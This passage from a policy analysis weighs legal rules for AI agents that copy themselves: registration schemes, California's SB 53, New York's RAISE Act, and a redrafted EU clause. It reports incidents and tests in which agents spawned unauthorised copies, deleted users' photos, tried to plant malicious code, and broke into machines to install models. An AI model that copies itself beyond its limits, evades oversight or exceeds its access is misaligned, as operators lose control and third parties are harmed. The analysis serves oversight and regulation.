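*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes allowing agents to copy themselves but requiring each copy to be "registered at the moment of replication".

In outline, the scheme has a company register an agent under its own name and sign an electronic instrument that sets the agent's limits. For copying, the limits cover the purpose, the number of copies and generations, which machines the copies may run on, how much they may spend and when their credentials expire. When the agent tries to copy itself, a program first checks the request against these limits. The new copy gets its own entry in the register, linked to its parent's, and a credential that gives it no more authority than its parent has. If the company revokes the original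 agent's authority, every descendant loses its authority too.

The scheme also sets a ceiling for the whole group, because limits on each agent are not enough. If an agent may start five copies, and its copies may do the same for two more generations, one agent can lead to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 copies. A copy that needs a decision can ask the responsible person, and the agent that created it may not approve the request in that person's place. If the group sends more requests than that person can handle, the software narrows what the group may do or stops further copying.

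This would suit the retailer whose recruitment agent started 39 copies of itself. It would also have helped the family in Munich find out which company's agent deleted their photographs, if the copy had kept its credential.

The registration scheme offers much less protection against a copy that nobody registered. Blycha and colleagues rely on banks, cloud companies and other businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Such refusals might stop an agent from renting a server with its operator's credit card, a case that the security and criminal laws described earlier do not cover. But a worm that breaks into television boxes buys nothing, and the boxes would not check its registration. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme cannot prevent people from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside it.

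The design is also untested, though its proponents plan simulations to compare different settings. One company, Nooriam, develops the two protocols the register relies on. A government that adopted the scheme would depend for certification on whoever controls those protocols. The paper suggests that an independent standards body could eventually take over.

The AI Act already requires providers to register high-risk systems from Annex III in an EU database before release. But the database records each system and its provider, not every running copy, and most agents fall outside Annex III. According to Blycha and colleagues, Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents, which would be closer to their proposal.

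### American rules on loss of control

American lawmakers have mostly regulated loss of control over AI rather than self-replication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state. These duties are clearer than the AI Act's duties before release, which are in dispute.

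The reporting duty in SB 53 is narrower. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but theft or escape of a model's weights, or loss of control of the model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature chose broader wording when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill defined a "safety incident" to include a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of its weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It required developers to report such incidents within 72 hours. Amendments made before the law's start date of 1 January 2027 brought much of it closer to California's, so the original wording is more useful as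 a drafting example than as a guide to what developers must now report.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, could expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Existing American computer crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. EU criminal law has the same gap. The article adds that one large AI provider's contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, so a law that names only "the company" would leave room for dispute over which company is liable.

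Voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October come closest to covering self-replication. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, the agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it. They recommend that organisations tell affected parties, preserve evidence and check containment before resuming the activity.

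This definition doesn't require damage. The article gives the example of tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. Investigators found no resulting harm. (The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for commercial products.)

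The differences show up if a model copies its weights to a rented server without permission and damages nothing:

| Rule | Status | Would the developer have to report the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | In force | No, because the list contains only harms |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, within 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk |
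| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Since amended | Probably, within 72 hours |
| US practices on control incidents | Voluntary | No duty, but the practices recommend sharing information |

### Testing a one-sentence ban

The simplest version of the red line the EU could adopt is "No AI system may copy itself without human approval." Six cases, some ordinary and some less so, show how this rule would work.

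If a company uses a separate program to back up its agent every night, the agent has not copied itself. If the agent runs the backup, it breaks the rule unless it has approval. The draft doesn't specify whether somebody must approve each backup or the company's general approval is enough.

The same question arises when a cloud service automatically starts more instances of a chatbot. The Commission treats all the components that let an AI system function as part of the system, so the scaling software may be part of the chatbot, in which case the chatbot is copying itself. It is also unclear whether an agent copies itself when it launches a sub-agent that runs on the same model with different instructions.

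A researcher who releases a worm on 33 laboratory machines in a security test has approved the copying, so the test is lawful, as it should be. But if the worm escapes and infects 500 other computers, the researcher can argue that the approval covered copying in general.

The person who downloads an open-weight model does the copying, so the company that published it has nothing to fear from the rule.

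The biggest flaw in a ban on self-replication without human approval is that it would allow a criminal's worm, because the criminal approves the copying.

Several changes could address these failures. First, the rule must place the duty on a person, because software cannot owe one. The obvious choice is whoever operates the software.

Limits set in advance should then replace approval of each copy, an idea that Blycha and colleagues work out in detail. An operator who allows up to 200 instances in two data centres has already authorised the 150th and doesn't need to approve it separately. This covers automatic scaling and sub-agents.

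The operator's approval cannot be enough for copying software to somebody else's computer, so the owner of each machine, or whoever is entitled to decide for the owner, must also have agreed. This requirement covers a criminal's worm and a test that escapes onto other people's machines. The operator's approval is still necessary because an agent that rents a server for an unwanted copy has the hosting company's agreement but has exceeded its operator's limits.

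"Copy itself" also needs a definition. It can exclude backup files that are not running, but it should include installing another program that continues the same task. In Palisade's experiment, Claude installed a Qwen model on the machines it broke into, so a rule limited to exact copies would have missed the most successful system in the test. If the rule covers "software" instead of "AI systems", nobody has to decide whether a worm makes inferences.

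No operator can guarantee perfect control, so the duty should be to take reasonable measures, with a further duty to act when they fail. The result might look like this:

1. Anyone who operates software that can start working copies of itself, or of another program that continues its task, must set limits in advance on the number, location and lifetime of the copies, and take reasonable measures to enforce them.
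2. The limits may include only machines whose owners have agreed to this use.
3. An operator who learns of a copy outside the limits must stop it if possible and report it within 72 hours, whether or not it has done damage.
4. The authority may order hosting companies and internet providers to isolate such a copy.

| Case | One-sentence ban | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | Unclear | Allowed, because the stored copy is not running |
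| Automatic scaling | Probably forbidden | Allowed within the limits |
| Sub-agents | Unclear | Allowed within the limits |
| Security test | Allowed, perhaps even after an escape | Allowed in the laboratory; an escape must be stopped and reported |
| Publishing an open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Criminal's worm | Allowed | Forbidden, and hosting companies can be ordered to isolate it |

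The first four paragraphs would still not cover the open-weight model, because its publisher doesn't operate the copies. A fifth paragraph could require publishers to test whether a model can spread and to disclose the result. At Palisade's prices, 50 one-hour runs on two processors, each costing $2 an hour, would cost $200 in computing, but building a realistic test would cost far more in staff time.

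It is harder to decide what should follow from a bad result. Banning publication would block models of modest size even though similar ones can already be downloaded. A duty to disclose would at least alert network defenders, but it would also help criminals choose a model. It might be wiser to send the detailed results only to the AI Office.

### What the EU could change, and how quickly

The EU can act in several ways without a new law, but the quicker ones can carry only part of the repaired clause.

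| Route | Whom it could bind | What it could do about copying | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | Nobody | Explain how existing terms apply to copies | Six months to a year |
| Updated Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Add limits, tests and reports for the most capable models | Under a year |
| Delegated act | Providers of general-purpose models | Bring more models under the existing duties | Six months to a year |
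| New prohibition in Article 5 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Ban the release or use of AI systems that copy without limits | One to three years |
| Separate law | Anyone | Contain the whole clause | Three years or more |

These times are estimates based on how long earlier measures took. The Commission approved its draft guidelines on the definition of an AI system six months after the Act entered into force and adopted them almost six months later. Similar guidelines could settle whether forty identical copies are one system, or whether a test that accidentally reaches the internet still counts as research. But they could not create a duty to report a harmless copy, because the Court of Justice would look for that duty in the Act itself.

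Experts took a little over nine months to draft the Code of Practice, from September 2024 to July 2025, and amending a few measures should be quicker. The Code already covers the escape of weights, but its five-day reporting deadline does not clearly cover an agent that copies only the program surrounding its model. Adding that case would be the most useful change. An update could also require signatories to set a separate risk tier for replication. Neither change would bind Meta or other companies that have not signed the Code.

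The Commission can change the compute threshold for systemic risk and the criteria for designating models through delegated acts. Parliament and the member states have three months to object to such an act, and can extend this by another three. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations would cover a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, but would just miss Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which also copied itself in Palisade's tests. The provider of a small model above the threshold could still rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

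The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list by delegated act, but only within areas already on it, such as employment. Self-replication is not an area of use, so the Commission cannot use this power to add it to the list.

Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to add a new prohibition. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, which gives supporters a regular occasion to ask for one. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force. The Digital Omnibus took just over eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, and lawmakers added its two bans on sexual content during the negotiations. A prohibition can therefore pass quickly when there is broad agreement on what to forbid. Agreement is much easier to reach on intimate images made without consent than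 on copying, most of which is harmless.

A new prohibition in Article 5 would also be subject to the Act's limits. It would not cover worms that follow fixed rules, and unless lawmakers changed Article 2(8), it would remain unclear whether the prohibition applied to tests before release.

Only a separate law could easily bind hosting companies and operators of ordinary software as well. If the EU extended the criminal offences instead, it would need a directive, which national parliaments would then have to implement. The directive on attacks against information systems gave them about two years to do so.

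### Whether the EU needs a new rule

The Commission's position is that the EU does not need new rules. Soares reported that a spokesperson, asked in September about proposals to slow down AI development, said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Henna Virkkunen also considers the EU well equipped.

Supporters of new rules reply that the Act mentions copying only in a recital, which is not binding. This matters mainly for developers of small open-weight models and operators of agents outside the high-risk list, who have no duty comparable to the one Article 55 places on frontier providers. The Commission's answer is convincing only if the danger comes mainly from the largest models, and the experiments of 2026 make that harder to believe.

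Opponents also defend the Act as deliberately technology-neutral. A law that names a current threat may be out of date by the time it applies, which is why the Budapest Convention doesn't mention worms. But self-replication is a behaviour rather than a technology, and software has done it for decades. The Act is also not strictly neutral, since it sets a threshold in computing operations and bans building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Neutrality is a good reason to write "software" instead of "AI system" in the clause, but it is not a good reason to leave copying out of the law.

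A better objection is that harmful spreading is already unlawful. Somebody who releases a worm commits several crimes, and a company that sells a defective agent must compensate the families whose data the agent deletes. Authorities in the United States are also trying to use existing laws. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

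Supporters of specific rules reply that criminal law requires intent and liability law requires damage, so neither applies when an agent spreads without being told to and has not yet harmed anyone. Opponents could accept this and propose punishing recklessness or reviving the AI Liability Directive instead. Either would give companies a reason to be careful, and lawmakers would not have to define what counts as a copy. Whether that would be enough depends largely on whether a company's mistake can be undone.

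Supporters of such rules tend to overstate their case slightly when they call an outbreak "irreversible", since outbreaks can shrink, as Mirai infections did under quarantine. But Mirai has never disappeared completely, and an AI-driven worm would probably be harder to remove. This difficulty is a decent argument for a duty to report a copy early, while there are only a few machines to clean. It is a weaker argument for banning the ability to copy, because open-weight models that have it are already on thousands of people's computers.

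The repaired clause is mainly for companies that would obey it and for hosting companies that currently have no clear duty to act, so it is not very important that criminals will ignore it, as they do the existing offences. But law-abiding businesses would bear most of the cost. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each starts 20 sub-agents a day, registering every copy would produce 20,000 entries a day, or over seven million a year. Setting one limit for the whole group would cost far less and lose little useful information, since an authority would rarely need to know about copies within the limit.

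The most practical disagreement is about enforcement. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs more political backing. He wants clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", with fines large enough to deter, but not a ban on research. He also signed the call for red lines and supports a liability act, which makes his position less comfortable for the Commission than it sounds. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, says that requests for information are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

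Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that more staff would solve the problem. They think the Act's approach may suit traditional and even generative AI but not agents, because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each human actor has a clear role. In their view policymakers must "change course, and soon". Self-replication supports this criticism, since none of these assumptions holds for a copy on a stranger's server. But a rule on copying would address only a small part of their objection. They also warn that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to regulate agents.

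A new rule could worsen the staff shortage, depending on what it requires the authority to do. An AI Office with fewer than 150 people could not realistically check every company's limits on copying. It could handle reports of copies that have exceeded their limits, and would learn from them about incidents that it now sometimes discovers through the press. The power to order isolation is the most demanding part of the clause. To use it well, an authority would need people on duty at night and at weekends who can trace a copy, find out who hosts it and decide within hours whether switching off the machine would do more harm than the copy.
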